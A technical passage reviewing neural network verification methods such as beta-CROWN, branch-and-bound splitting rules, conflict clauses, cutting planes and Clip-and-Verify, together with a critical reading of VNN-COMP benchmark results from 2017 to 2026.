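- **a active:** f(x) ≥ (0.75 − β)x − 0.25. With β = 0.75, the bound rises from −1 to −0.25.
- **a inactive:** f(x) ≥ (β − 0.25)x − 0.25. With β = 0.25, the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.25.

This requires only a small change to CROWN. After the backward pass goes through a ReLU layer, the verifier adds β or −β to the coefficient of each split neuron's z. It tunes the β values and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed l and u, the best α and β give a bound equal to the minimum of the LP with all split constraints included.

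Both branches still fail to prove f(x) ≥ −0.1, because the upper line for c comes from its old bounds, [−1.5, 0.5], and still allows an output of 0.25 at x = 0. Recomputing c's bounds in each branch solves this:

- **a active:** x is at least 0, so c has bounds [−0.5, 0.5] and its upper line becomes x/2. Then f(x) ≥ x/2, and with β = 0.5 the bound is 0.
- **a inactive:** x is at most 0, so c's pre-activation is at most −0.5. Both neurons are inactive and f = 0.

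The formula in *Beta-CROWN* for a neuron's bounds includes only splits in earlier layers. Neurons a and c are in the same layer, so the recomputation here must also apply a split to the other neurons in its layer.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues computed all intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only the bounds of the neurons they split, because recomputing all of them for every subproblem took too long. The looser bounds leave more subproblems, but each takes so little time that the search usually finishes sooner. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that by 2025 α,β-CROWN had a component called Clip-and-Verify that tightens intermediate bounds during the search.

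Splitting on c first would have avoided the problem. If c is inactive, f(x) ≥ αx, and α = 0 gives a bound of 0. If c is active, f(x) ≥ (α − 1)x + 0.5, and α = 1 gives a bound of 0.5. These two cases prove the property without β or new intermediate bounds. The verifier must tune α again in each branch, because the old value of 0.25 would give a bound of −0.25 in both.

### Impossible branches

Suppose the verifier splits a first, keeps c's old bounds, and then has to split c as well. In each of the four resulting cases, every neuron has a fixed phase, so f is linear.

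| Neuron a | Neuron c | f(x) | Bound without β | Best bound with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | x | −1 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | 0.5 − x | −0.5 | no upper limit |

Without β, two cases still fail even when no neurons remain to split, so branch and bound with CROWN or α-CROWN alone is incomplete. *Fast and Complete* therefore calls an LP solver as a last resort. In its experiments, this happened once 12,000 subproblems were open.

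Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that the method is complete if an LP detects every impossible case. The second row of the table is a counterexample. This case is possible, since it covers x from 0 to 0.5, but its bound without β is −1 and its true minimum is 0. This does not affect their algorithm, because its last resort uses the LP to compute a bound as well as to test feasibility.

The fourth case is impossible, because a is inactive only for x ≤ 0 and c is active only for x ≥ 0.5. With multipliers β_a and β_c, the lower bound is the minimum over the box of

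0.5 − x + β_a · x − β_c · (x − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5β_c + (β_a − β_c − 1)x.

Choosing β_a = β_c + 1 removes x and leaves 0.5 + 0.5β_c, which grows without limit as β_c grows. The same happens in any impossible branch where all phases are fixed. Because the constraints contradict each other, some weighted combination of them is positive on the entire input box, and scaling up the weights raises the bound without limit.

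The verifier doesn't have to follow this growth for long, because it discards a branch as soon as the bound passes the required value, whether or not the branch is possible. If a few gradient steps don't raise the bound that far, the branch stays open, which adds time but cannot produce a false proof. Once every neuron has a fixed phase, only the β values remain to tune, and the problem is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. Gradient steps with a suitable step size then always reach the best bound, so β-CROWN is complete without an LP solver.

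### The α-CROWN experiments

Xu and colleagues tested α-CROWN with branch and bound on three robustly trained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, named Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). For each query, the tools had to determine whether changing an image by up to a given ε could make the network prefer one particular wrong label. Every tool had one hour per query, and the new verifier used one processor core and one graphics card. The table gives average times and the share of queries that timed out.

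| Queries | BaBSR | MIPplanet | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 s, 0% | 1,462 s, 16.5% | 12 s, 0% |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s, 0% | 1,912 s, 43.5% | 42 s, 0% |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s, 35.2% | 2,172 s, 46.2% | 634 s, 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,326 s, 50.3% | 3,088 s, 79.4% | 375 s, 8.5% |
| Deep | 2,855 s, 54.0% | 2,843 s, 73.6% | 82 s, 1.6% |

BaBSR's running times defined the three difficulty levels, so its lack of timeouts on the easy and medium queries is not evidence of its strength. α-CROWN chose splits by BaBSR's rule, so its advantage over BaBSR came from the bounds and the hardware.

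A further test separated the effects of tuning and batching. Times are average seconds per query.

| Version | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes not tuned | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, no batches | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Both | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Batching alone was slower than solving LPs because the untuned bounds were so loose that solving extra subproblems barely helped. A GPU is therefore useful only if the bounds are already tight.

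### The β-CROWN experiments

Wang and colleagues used the same three networks with 100 queries each and again allowed one hour per query.

| Network | BaBSR | MIPplanet | α-CROWN | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,850 s, 68% | 695 s, 17% | 118 s, 3% |
| Wide | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,418 s, 46% | 496 s, 9% | 78 s, 2% |
| Deep | 2,751 s, 39% | 2,302 s, 40% | 106 s, 1% | 5.7 s, 0% |

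The averages understate the difference on the queries that β-CROWN solved. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts on Base contribute 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the other 97 queries averaged about 10 seconds.

The comparison with α-CROWN is less direct because Wang and colleagues took the other tools' results from earlier publications and ran β-CROWN on a newer graphics card. They also used a better splitting rule, filtered smart branching, which computes actual bounds for the most promising splits before choosing one. With BaBSR's rule, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds on Base and 118 on Wide.

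A test on one machine, with the same splitting rule throughout, shows what each kind of variable contributes:

| Variables tuned | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| α only | 164 s | 149 s | 8.6 s |
| β only | 163 s | 89 s | 8.4 s |
| both | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s |

Adding β to α cut the average time by 28% on Base and by almost half on Wide. This useful gain is only a small part of the roughly sixfold difference between the two published verifiers, so the rest must come from the hardware, the splitting rule and a better implementation.

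The much larger gain over BaBSR comes mainly from how many subproblems β-CROWN can visit. On Base, BaBSR averaged about one subproblem every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN processed about 1,760 per second. β-CROWN also visited about 200 times as many in total, so its search was not more selective.

Without a GPU, on a single CPU core, β-CROWN averaged 249 seconds on Base with 4% timeouts, still more than nine times faster than BaBSR. On Deep, the GPU made it eight times faster, cutting the time from 47 seconds to 5.7.

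For small, fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues went back to using a mixed-integer solver for some of the intermediate bounds and gave it 80% of the time budget. Good initial bounds justified the extra time, as they had for MIPVerify, but the approach was impractical for larger networks. Wang and colleagues describe all branch-and-bound verifiers, including their own, as limited to networks far smaller than those that classify full-size photographs.

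### Current implementations

α,β-CROWN still uses all of these methods. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' 2026 description, in which the tool tunes intermediate and final bounds together, handles splits with β-CROWN, and adds cuts to tighten the relaxation further. Its bounding library, auto_LiRPA, also covers residual connections, transformers and smooth activation functions. NeuralSAT, which adds clause learning in the style of Planet, uses the same library.

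Until 2026, α-CROWN was available only in Python, which made it awkward to call from verifiers in other languages. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ for this reason. On the 2025 competition benchmarks that Luna supports, they report bounds at least as tight as auto_LiRPA's and lower running times overall.

They attribute part of the difference to choices that the published algorithm leaves open. Luna starts each slope at the value CROWN would choose, creates slopes only for unstable neurons, and uses separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds. It never lets an intermediate bound get looser during tuning. Two implementations of α-CROWN can therefore return different bounds for the same query.

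Luna does not yet perform branch and bound itself, and it can tune slopes only for ReLUs. Like other leading tools, it uses floating-point arithmetic without ReluVal's outward rounding, so rounding errors can make its bounds unsound.

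## Choosing splits and learning from finished ones

β-CROWN can bound more than a thousand subproblems per second, but a badly chosen split still doubles the tree without bringing the proof any closer. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], splitting neuron c proves f(x) ≥ −0.1 in two cases, with bounds of 0 and 0.5. Splitting a leaves both halves at −0.25, and unless the verifier recomputes c's bounds, it ends up with four cases. In a larger search, a wasted split near the root means doing the whole remaining proof twice.

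Verifiers can avoid some of this work by spending more time choosing each split. They can also store what they learned from a finished subproblem, so they don't have to find the same contradiction again elsewhere in the search.

### From estimates to trial splits

BaBSR estimates every neuron's gain from a single backward pass, but it ignores how a split affects other neurons. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses BaBSR's scores only to shortlist neurons. It then computes actual bounds for both halves of each shortlisted neuron's split, and splits the neuron with the best result.

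A proof needs both halves, so it makes sense to compare the weaker ones. In the running example, c wins by 0 to −0.25.

De Palma and colleagues report that their verifier cut average running times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers, but that speedup also reflects new bounding methods and the use of a graphics processor. The effect of the splitting rule is better isolated in the β-CROWN experiments, where replacing BaBSR's rule with FSB cut the average time by almost half on the Base network and by a third on Wide.

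A trial split can itself be followed by further trial splits. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call this lookahead and treat FSB as the special case with a depth of one. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Shortlist some unstable neurons with a fast score.
2. For each one, simulate both phases and propagate the bounds.
3. In each half, let an ordinary rule such as BaBSR pick the next neuron, and simulate that split too.
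4. Score the resulting subproblems, combine the scores into one number for the original neuron, and restore the solver's state.
5. Split the neuron with the highest score.

Marabou scores a split by how many other neurons it makes stable. If the split fixes p neurons in one half and q in the other, its score is pq/(p + q + 1). Fixing nine and one gives about 0.8, while fixing five and five gives about 2.3, so the formula favours splits that make both halves easier. The shortlist is meant to contain the most undecided neurons, but the printed formula, max(u/l, l/u), gives the lowest score to neurons with l = −u, which are the most undecided.

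Simulating two levels takes time, so Davis and colleagues used lookahead only for the first five levels of the tree, where a bad choice wastes the most work. They tested it in Marabou with two base rules, BaBSR and pseudo-impact. Pseudo-impact estimates how much a neuron affects the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLUs. The table shows the number of queries solved within the 30-minute limit for each query.

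| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (regions defined by neuron phases) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (networks used in computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

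The paper's figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from the first row, where the number solved with BaBSR rose from 30 to 47. Over all 2,355 queries, the increase was 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The 57% also depends on a setting the paper calls depth. The verifier solved 47 NAP queries with depth set to 5, but only 36 with it set to either 4 or 6.

Lookahead saves time on long runs. It cut the time for one hard NN4Sys query from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds spent on lookahead, but raised the time for an easy NAP query from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

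α,β-CROWN gained less because it already used FSB. On six image benchmarks, lookahead solved 619 queries instead of 617. On queries that needed branch and bound, it was about 15% to 24% faster. Whether α,β-CROWN used lookahead for one, five or ten rounds made no difference to the number of queries it solved.

### Conflict clauses from Planet to Marabou

Planet already learned from contradictions by storing clauses that each forbid a combination of phases. A clause that lists every split on the finished branch doesn't help an ordinary tree search, which never returns to that branch. The clause can rule out something new only if it lists fewer splits than the branch, or if the search restarts and splits in a different order. Planet shortened its clauses by solving extra LPs, which took time after every contradiction.

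Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not continue this approach at first. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the 2019 version as Reluplex reimplemented from scratch, with its own LP engine and little reasoning about the network as a whole. That version could already tighten bounds symbolically and solve parts of a query in parallel. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, tested the 2021 and 2022 versions and noted that Marabou did not learn clauses.

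Even so, Marabou was a large improvement on Reluplex. In Duong and colleagues' tests, the 2021 version solved 184 of 186 ACAS Xu queries within 15 minutes each. Reluplex had solved 149 of 188 in two hours in Bunel and colleagues' comparison. Hardware accounts for part of the difference, since Marabou ran on a 64-core machine and Reluplex on a single core. Dividing the five-dimensional input region also helped, but this becomes impractical for images. The newer 2022 version of Marabou solved only 142 of the same 186 queries.

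*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) added clause learning to Marabou without Planet's extra LPs. When the linear constraints have no solution, the simplex computation also yields weights for the equations, and the weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds on the variables. PICID takes only the bounds involved in this contradiction and traces any that didn't come directly from splits back to the splits that caused them. It builds the clause from the phases chosen in all these splits.

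Suppose that in the running example the solver has set a to inactive and c to active while looking for an input with f ≤ −0.1. The output of a is at least x in either phase, and the output of an active c is exactly x − 0.5. Subtracting gives f ≥ 0.5, which contradicts f ≤ −0.1. This derivation doesn't use the phase of a, so the clause is "c is not active", the same one that Planet's filtering found. But simplex might instead have found that an inactive a requires x ≤ 0 while an active c requires x ≥ 0.5. That contradiction uses both phases and gives a longer clause, so the clause's length depends partly on which contradiction simplex happens to find.

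PICID also writes proofs that a separate program can check, so Isac and colleagues compared it with a version of Marabou that writes the same kind of proof. On queries both proved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average. It proved 95 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 82 for Marabou, and 209 digit queries, compared with 165. However, it found only 25 counterexamples for the digit networks, while Marabou found 36. PICID also uses a new SAT solver and a different splitting rule, so clause learning may not explain the whole gain.

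### NeuralSAT: clause learning with propagated bounds

NeuralSAT, which Duong and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs a search much like Planet's on top of the bound propagation library that α,β-CROWN uses. It first tries to find a counterexample with two attack algorithms. If they fail, it creates a true/false variable for the phase of each neuron and repeats these steps:

1. Propagate the clauses, as Planet does. If two clauses force opposite phases, go to step 5.
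2. Use an LP solver to check whether any input fits the phases chosen so far. If none does, go to step 5. Otherwise, use the LP to narrow the range of each input.
3. Propagate bounds from the narrowed inputs. If they rule out a violation, go to step 5. If they show that an undecided neuron is stable, record its phase.
4. Choose an undecided neuron by FSB, give it a phase, and return to step 1. If no undecided neuron remains, the answer is SAT.
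5. Trace the contradiction back to the splits that caused it, store them as a clause, undo splits, and return to step 1. If no split remains to undo, the answer is UNSAT.

On the running example, the first bound of −0.25 is inconclusive, so NeuralSAT splits c. If it tries the active phase first, the bound is 0.5 and it learns the clause "c is not active". Clause propagation then makes c inactive, the bound becomes 0, and no decisions are left to undo. The clause saves no work here, since plain branch and bound also needs only these two cases.

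Clauses become useful when they interact. Suppose a solver has clauses that force neuron 2 to be active whenever neuron 1 is, and neuron 4 to be active whenever neuron 2 is. Two more clauses force 3 to be active when 1 is active and 5 is inactive, and prevent 3 and 4 from both being active. The third split made 5 inactive, and the sixth now makes 1 active. Propagation then makes 2, 3 and 4 active, which is a contradiction. The solver traces it back to those two splits and adds the clause "1 is inactive or 5 is active". The contradiction doesn't depend on splits four and five, so the solver jumps back to the state after split three, where the new clause immediately forces 1 to be inactive.

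NeuralSAT also restarts after exploring 300 branches or spending 50 seconds. It discards its splits, keeps its clauses, and then splits neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested the effect on 60 hard queries about colour-photograph classifiers, with 30 minutes per query. Restarts increased the number of proofs from 38 to 58, a 53% increase. The experiment switched off only the restarts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning, though it is often read as evidence for it. A new splitting order can help a run that is going badly even without clauses, and no version of NeuralSAT in the study restarted without them.

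Their argument from clause size is also weaker than it looks. In the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the clauses contained 16 phases on average. A clause of that size could exclude up to 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ phase combinations, but that is only one in 65,536 of the total, and most of the excluded ones are impossible anyway or would never have come up in the search.

α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of the hard queries without learning clauses. Across all five benchmarks in the study, it proved 452 properties and NeuralSAT 411. This isn't a clean test of clause learning either, because α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT ran with its default settings.

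### What survives from 2017

NeuralSAT's loop closely matches Planet's. Both propagate clauses, infer phases from bounds, test feasibility with an LP and learn from contradictions. Both also jump back over irrelevant splits, as Reluplex did. They differ mainly in how they compute bounds. Planet inferred phases from plain intervals and kept the triangles it had built before the search. NeuralSAT recomputes linear bounds at each step, so it needs the LP solver only for the phases already chosen and the input ranges.

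A comparison by Isac and colleagues suggests how much bounding matters. PICID and NeuralSAT both learn clauses, and both ran on 180 ACAS Xu queries without a graphics processor. NeuralSAT proved 135 and PICID 95. On the proofs that all the tools in the test completed, NeuralSAT averaged 49 seconds and PICID 226. Part of the gap comes from PICID's much more detailed proofs, but Isac and colleagues attribute its limited scalability to its lack of the fast incomplete methods that leading verifiers use.

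### Cuts

A clause has no effect until the solver has fixed all but one of its phases. A cut can help earlier because it is a linear constraint added to the relaxation. A good cut excludes solutions that the relaxation allows but the network can't produce.

In the running example, the triangles reach their bound of −0.25 at x = 0, with an output of 0 for a and 0.25 for c. The real network never does this. For every x in [−1, 1], the outputs satisfy

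d_c ≤ d_a/2.

If c is inactive, its output is 0. If c is active, x − 0.5 is at most x/2 because x is at most 1. With this cut, f = d_a − d_c is at least d_a/2, which is never negative, so the property holds without any split. The cut gives a tighter bound than any choice of slopes because it links two neurons, whereas each triangle constrains only one.

GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of β-CROWN, makes it possible to use such constraints in bound propagation. It treats a cut as β-CROWN treats a split: it multiplies the constraint by a number γ ≥ 0 and adds the result to the lower bound. Here this gives

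f ≥ d_a − d_c + γ(d_c − d_a/2).

The term in brackets is never positive on a real input, so the bound remains valid. With γ = 1, the output of c cancels and d_a/2 remains. The verifier tunes γ by gradient steps along with α and β, so it needs no LP and can still handle many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

The difficulty is finding good cuts. BICCOS, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces, derives them from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. Let t be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, as in the mixed-integer encoding, and let the relaxation use any value in between. If a proved subproblem had k neurons fixed as active and others fixed as inactive, the cut is

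(sum of t over the active ones) − (sum of t over the inactive ones) ≤ k − 1.

Only the combination of phases proved impossible violates this, so the cut is a conflict clause written as an inequality. In the running example, a can't be inactive while c is active, which gives the cut t_c ≤ t_a. This cut doesn't improve the root bound, because t_a can be anything from 0 to 1 at the point where the triangles are loosest. But if the verifier splits on a, t_a is 0 in the half where a is inactive, so the cut forces t_c to 0 too. The bound in that half rises from −0.25 to 0 without a split on c or new bounds for it.

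Like clauses, these cuts work better when short, so BICCOS scores how much each neuron contributed and drops those that contributed little. It also searches several trees to find more cuts. Its developers report that it finds hundreds of useful cuts per search, verifies more queries on a wide range of benchmarks, and works on networks too large for earlier cutting methods. Both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are still part of α,β-CROWN in the 2026 description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

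### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the input region

β-CROWN adds split constraints to the final bound but usually leaves the bounds of the hidden neurons as they were. This is why splitting a failed in the running example: c kept bounds that were valid for the whole region. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) closes this gap by using linear constraints to cut away parts of the input box and then tightening the inner bounds on what remains. Making a active requires x ≥ 0, so the box [−1, 1] shrinks to [0, 1]. The recomputed bounds for c then prove this half without a further split.

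The verifier can also clip the region without a split, by using the linear bound on the output. With a slope of 1 for neuron a, CROWN gives f(x) ≥ 0.75x − 0.25. The minimum of this bound is −1, which is too low to prove the property, but a violation needs f(x) ≤ −0.1, which is possible only if x ≤ 0.2. On the clipped box [−1, 0.2], c's pre-activation is at most −0.3, so c is inactive, f equals the output of a, and the property holds. Clipping needs only one division here, while Planet reached the same conclusion by solving LPs with the violation included.

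With several inputs, a verifier can clip their ranges one at a time. For each input, it sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input's bound. This is much faster than solving an LP but removes less of the region, because the result must still be a box.

According to the developers' description in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, clipping more than halved both the problem size and the total running time on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles into a stable state. These problems suit clipping because they tend to have few inputs, with six in the competition's Lyapunov benchmark. The gain on image classifiers may be smaller because, with thousands of pixels, one constraint usually does little to narrow the range of any single pixel.

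### How much learned facts add when bounds are strong

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* offers the closest comparison because it adds the same kind of learning to a slow-bounding verifier and a fast one. Before the search, the method fixes each unstable neuron in each phase in turn and quickly tightens the bounds. If one phase is impossible, the other must hold everywhere. If one phase forces another neuron's phase, the method records that implication. In the running example, making neuron a inactive forces c to be inactive, so the solver can reject the impossible fourth case from the implication alone.

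The method uses these implications to discard subproblems and to shorten conflict clauses and cuts. Each pair of trials also gives bounds that hold without any split, since every input belongs to one of the two halves. For example, if a neuron's lower bound is 0.1 with a active and 0.3 with a inactive, that neuron is always active because both bounds are positive. Davis and colleagues had avoided this step in α,β-CROWN because they considered it unsound with α-CROWN's bounds, which can get looser after a split. But a looser bound is still valid. The later paper proves that the combined bound is sound and uses it in both verifiers.

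Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result before and after adding the method. The baselines already learned from finished subproblems, Marabou through PICID and α,β-CROWN through BICCOS. The time limit per query was 20 minutes for Marabou and 200 to 360 seconds for α,β-CROWN.

| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99, 124 | 1,724, 795 | 142, 76 |
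| Marabou, digits | 102, 137 | 16, 13 | 13, 38 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 242, 266 | 3,983, 2,309 | 43, 26 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91, 92 | 2,447, 1,583 | 5.1, 4.3 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88, 90 | 4,434, 2,713 | 13.3, 10.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95, 97 | 9,096, 2,652 | 17.9, 16.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131, 135 | 1,684, 1,763 | 31.0, 30.0 |

The averages cover only solved queries, so those after the change include some harder queries. Marabou proved 10% to 34% more properties, although it found 21 fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP. α,β-CROWN proved only nine more properties (about 2%) across all four benchmarks.

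In the CNN-B-Adv row, the method eliminated 71% of the subproblems but reduced the running time by only 10%. α,β-CROWN spent about 2 milliseconds per subproblem there, compared with about 80 for Marabou on ACAS Xu, a far smaller network. Avoiding a subproblem therefore saved little time, and the trial splits and clause shortening added some.

Even in Marabou, the clauses may not be the main cause of the gain. On ACAS Xu, checking the implications discarded only about 1% of the subproblems, while the trial splits tightened an average of 733 bounds per query. The study counts how often each component succeeded but does not switch them off one at a time, so much of the improvement may come from better bounds at the root rather than from learning.

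## Reading the benchmark record from 2017 to 2026

Few studies run Reluplex, Planet or Neurify alongside current verifiers on equal hardware. Most of the evidence for progress since 2017 comes from testing each new tool against slightly older ones, or on queries that older tools were run on years earlier. Together, these comparisons show that verifiers have become much faster, but not how much of the gain comes from better algorithms.

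### The links in the chain

| Earlier tool | Later tools | Shared queries | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, Planet | BaBSB, MIPplanet | 188 ACAS Xu queries | one core each |
| Reluplex | Neurify | ACAS Xu properties | eight cores for Neurify |
| Neurify | Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet, BaBSB | 5,000 image queries | one core each |
| Neurify | α,β-CROWN and two other GPU tools | the same 5,000 queries | one core against a graphics card |
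| Marabou | α,β-CROWN | 2024 competition | cloud machines of equal cost |
| Reluplex, Neurify | entrants of 2025 and 2026 | ACAS Xu properties | unrelated machines |

The first five rows are direct comparisons and the last is indirect. The table does not directly compare Planet or Reluplex with a GPU verifier. They can be compared indirectly through MIPplanet, which Xu and colleagues later compared with α-CROWN.

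The fourth row comes closest to comparing an early tool with current ones. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) extends the study in which Neurify solved 871 of 2,500 queries about digits and 915 of 2,500 about colour photographs. Every query allowed changes of up to 0.012 per pixel, or about three grey levels. For each group of tools, the table counts the queries that at least one tool solved and the queries that every tool solved.

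| Queries | At least one of five CPU tools | All five | At least one of three GPU tools | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 on digits | 1,913 | 42 | 2,308 | 948 |
| 2,500 on photographs | 972 | 0 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

Together, the GPU tools solved about 2.6 times as many queries as Neurify in each set, but the two sets test different abilities. Most of the digit answers were proofs, while 946 of the CPU tools' 972 answers on photographs were counterexamples. Neurify can therefore have proved at most 26 properties on photographs, compared with 102 for the GPU tools, and its 915 solved queries there are mainly evidence that it was good at finding violations.

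### Which early tools entered the competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020, according to its website. Reluplex, Planet and Neurify were not among the entrants from 2024 to 2026, and König lists none of them in the top five for 2021 or 2022.

The successors to Reluplex, Planet and Neurify did better than the originals. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, finished third that year. It ran without a GPU and proved 690 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,292. Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026. König treats Planet as superseded by Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound verifiers. A later tool from that line, De Palma and colleagues' BaDNB, came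 third in 2021. Neurify is linked to the current winner partly through Shiqi Wang, the first author of both the Neurify and the β-CROWN papers.

Marabou's rank is weak evidence about Reluplex itself, because by then Marabou had added symbolic bound tightening and parallel solving.

### ACAS Xu after 2017

The ACAS Xu properties are the only test set used throughout the period. The competition version checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. In 2017, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per proof of property 1 and timed out on property 7.

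The table shows how many of the 186 queries each tool solved. The 2025 counts come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 counts come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| vibecheck | – | 186 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| Bright | – | 179 |
| ACT | – | 178 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |
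| SobolBox | 161 | 157 |
| n2v | – | 118 |
| SuperSimple | – | 92 |
| Agate | – | 85 |

In all, 139 of the properties hold and 47 fail. SobolBox only samples inputs, so its "proved" answers are well-founded guesses rather than proofs.

In 2025, nnenum solved all 186 queries in this benchmark without a GPU, on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores. The verifier computes the sets of values that each layer can produce and splits them where neurons change phase.

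Running times give a rough idea of when the progress happened. The 2026 list of times appears to begin with property 1, with one query for each of the 45 networks. PyRAT's times for these queries add up to just over 70 seconds, not counting start-up. In a 2018 comparison, Neurify took 459 seconds on property 1 and Reluplex took more than 443,560. Most of the speedup on this property had therefore arrived by 2018, and newer hardware could explain much of the remaining factor of six.

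Property 2 improved more after 2018. Neurify took 16,492 seconds on it, whereas the best current tools finish each of the 45 queries within the limit, so they take at most 5,220 seconds in total. They also settle property 7 in under two minutes, while Neurify took 564 seconds.

Small differences in the table mean little. NeuralSAT solved three fewer queries in 2026 than in 2025, although the two reports list the same version of its code. If those listings are right, the change came from the test conditions, not the method. Three tools each solved 186 queries, so the benchmark no longer separates the leaders. The newer isomorphic_acasxu benchmark still does. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of its queries, PyRAT solved 40 and vibecheck solved 38.

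### How VNN-COMP works

A benchmark is a set of related queries, which the competition calls instances. Whoever proposes the benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. These limits should total no more than six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. Developers choose their tool's settings before the organisers release the final instances.

The organisers run every tool on Amazon cloud machines of about equal cost. Each team picks one of three types:

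- 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU
- 32 virtual cores and an A10G graphics card with 24 GB of memory
- 8 virtual cores and an older V100 card with 16 GB

A correct answer scores 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero. Since 2024 there has been no bonus for speed.

For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by the highest total any tool reached and multiply by 100. A negative total counts as 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks. On the 2026 benchmark of networks trained to be robust, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 38 instances and scored 100, while vibecheck solved 33 and scored 330/380 × 100 = 86.8.

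This scoring gives every benchmark the same weight, so an instance counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. The cersyve benchmark, which checks safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, while safeNLP, which tests text classifiers, has 1,080. One cersyve instance therefore counts 90 times as much as one safeNLP instance.

The penalty for a mistake varies just as widely. In 2025, CORA answered 11 cersyve instances correctly and one wrongly, which left it with −40 points and a score of 0 on that benchmark. One wrong answer on safeNLP lowered its final score by only 1.4 points. Because a benchmark score cannot fall below 0, many mistakes on one benchmark lower the final score no more than a few do. Marabou finished third in 2024 even though the organisers marked 403 of its answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

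### Winners and scores

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports the first four wins, and the competition reports record those of 2025 and 2026. In 2024, it came first on all 21 benchmarks.

The main ranking comes from the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The highest possible score was therefore 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. There were 2,699 instances in 2025 and 3,373 in 2026.

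| Tool | 2025 score | 2025 solved | 2026 score | 2026 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |
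| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
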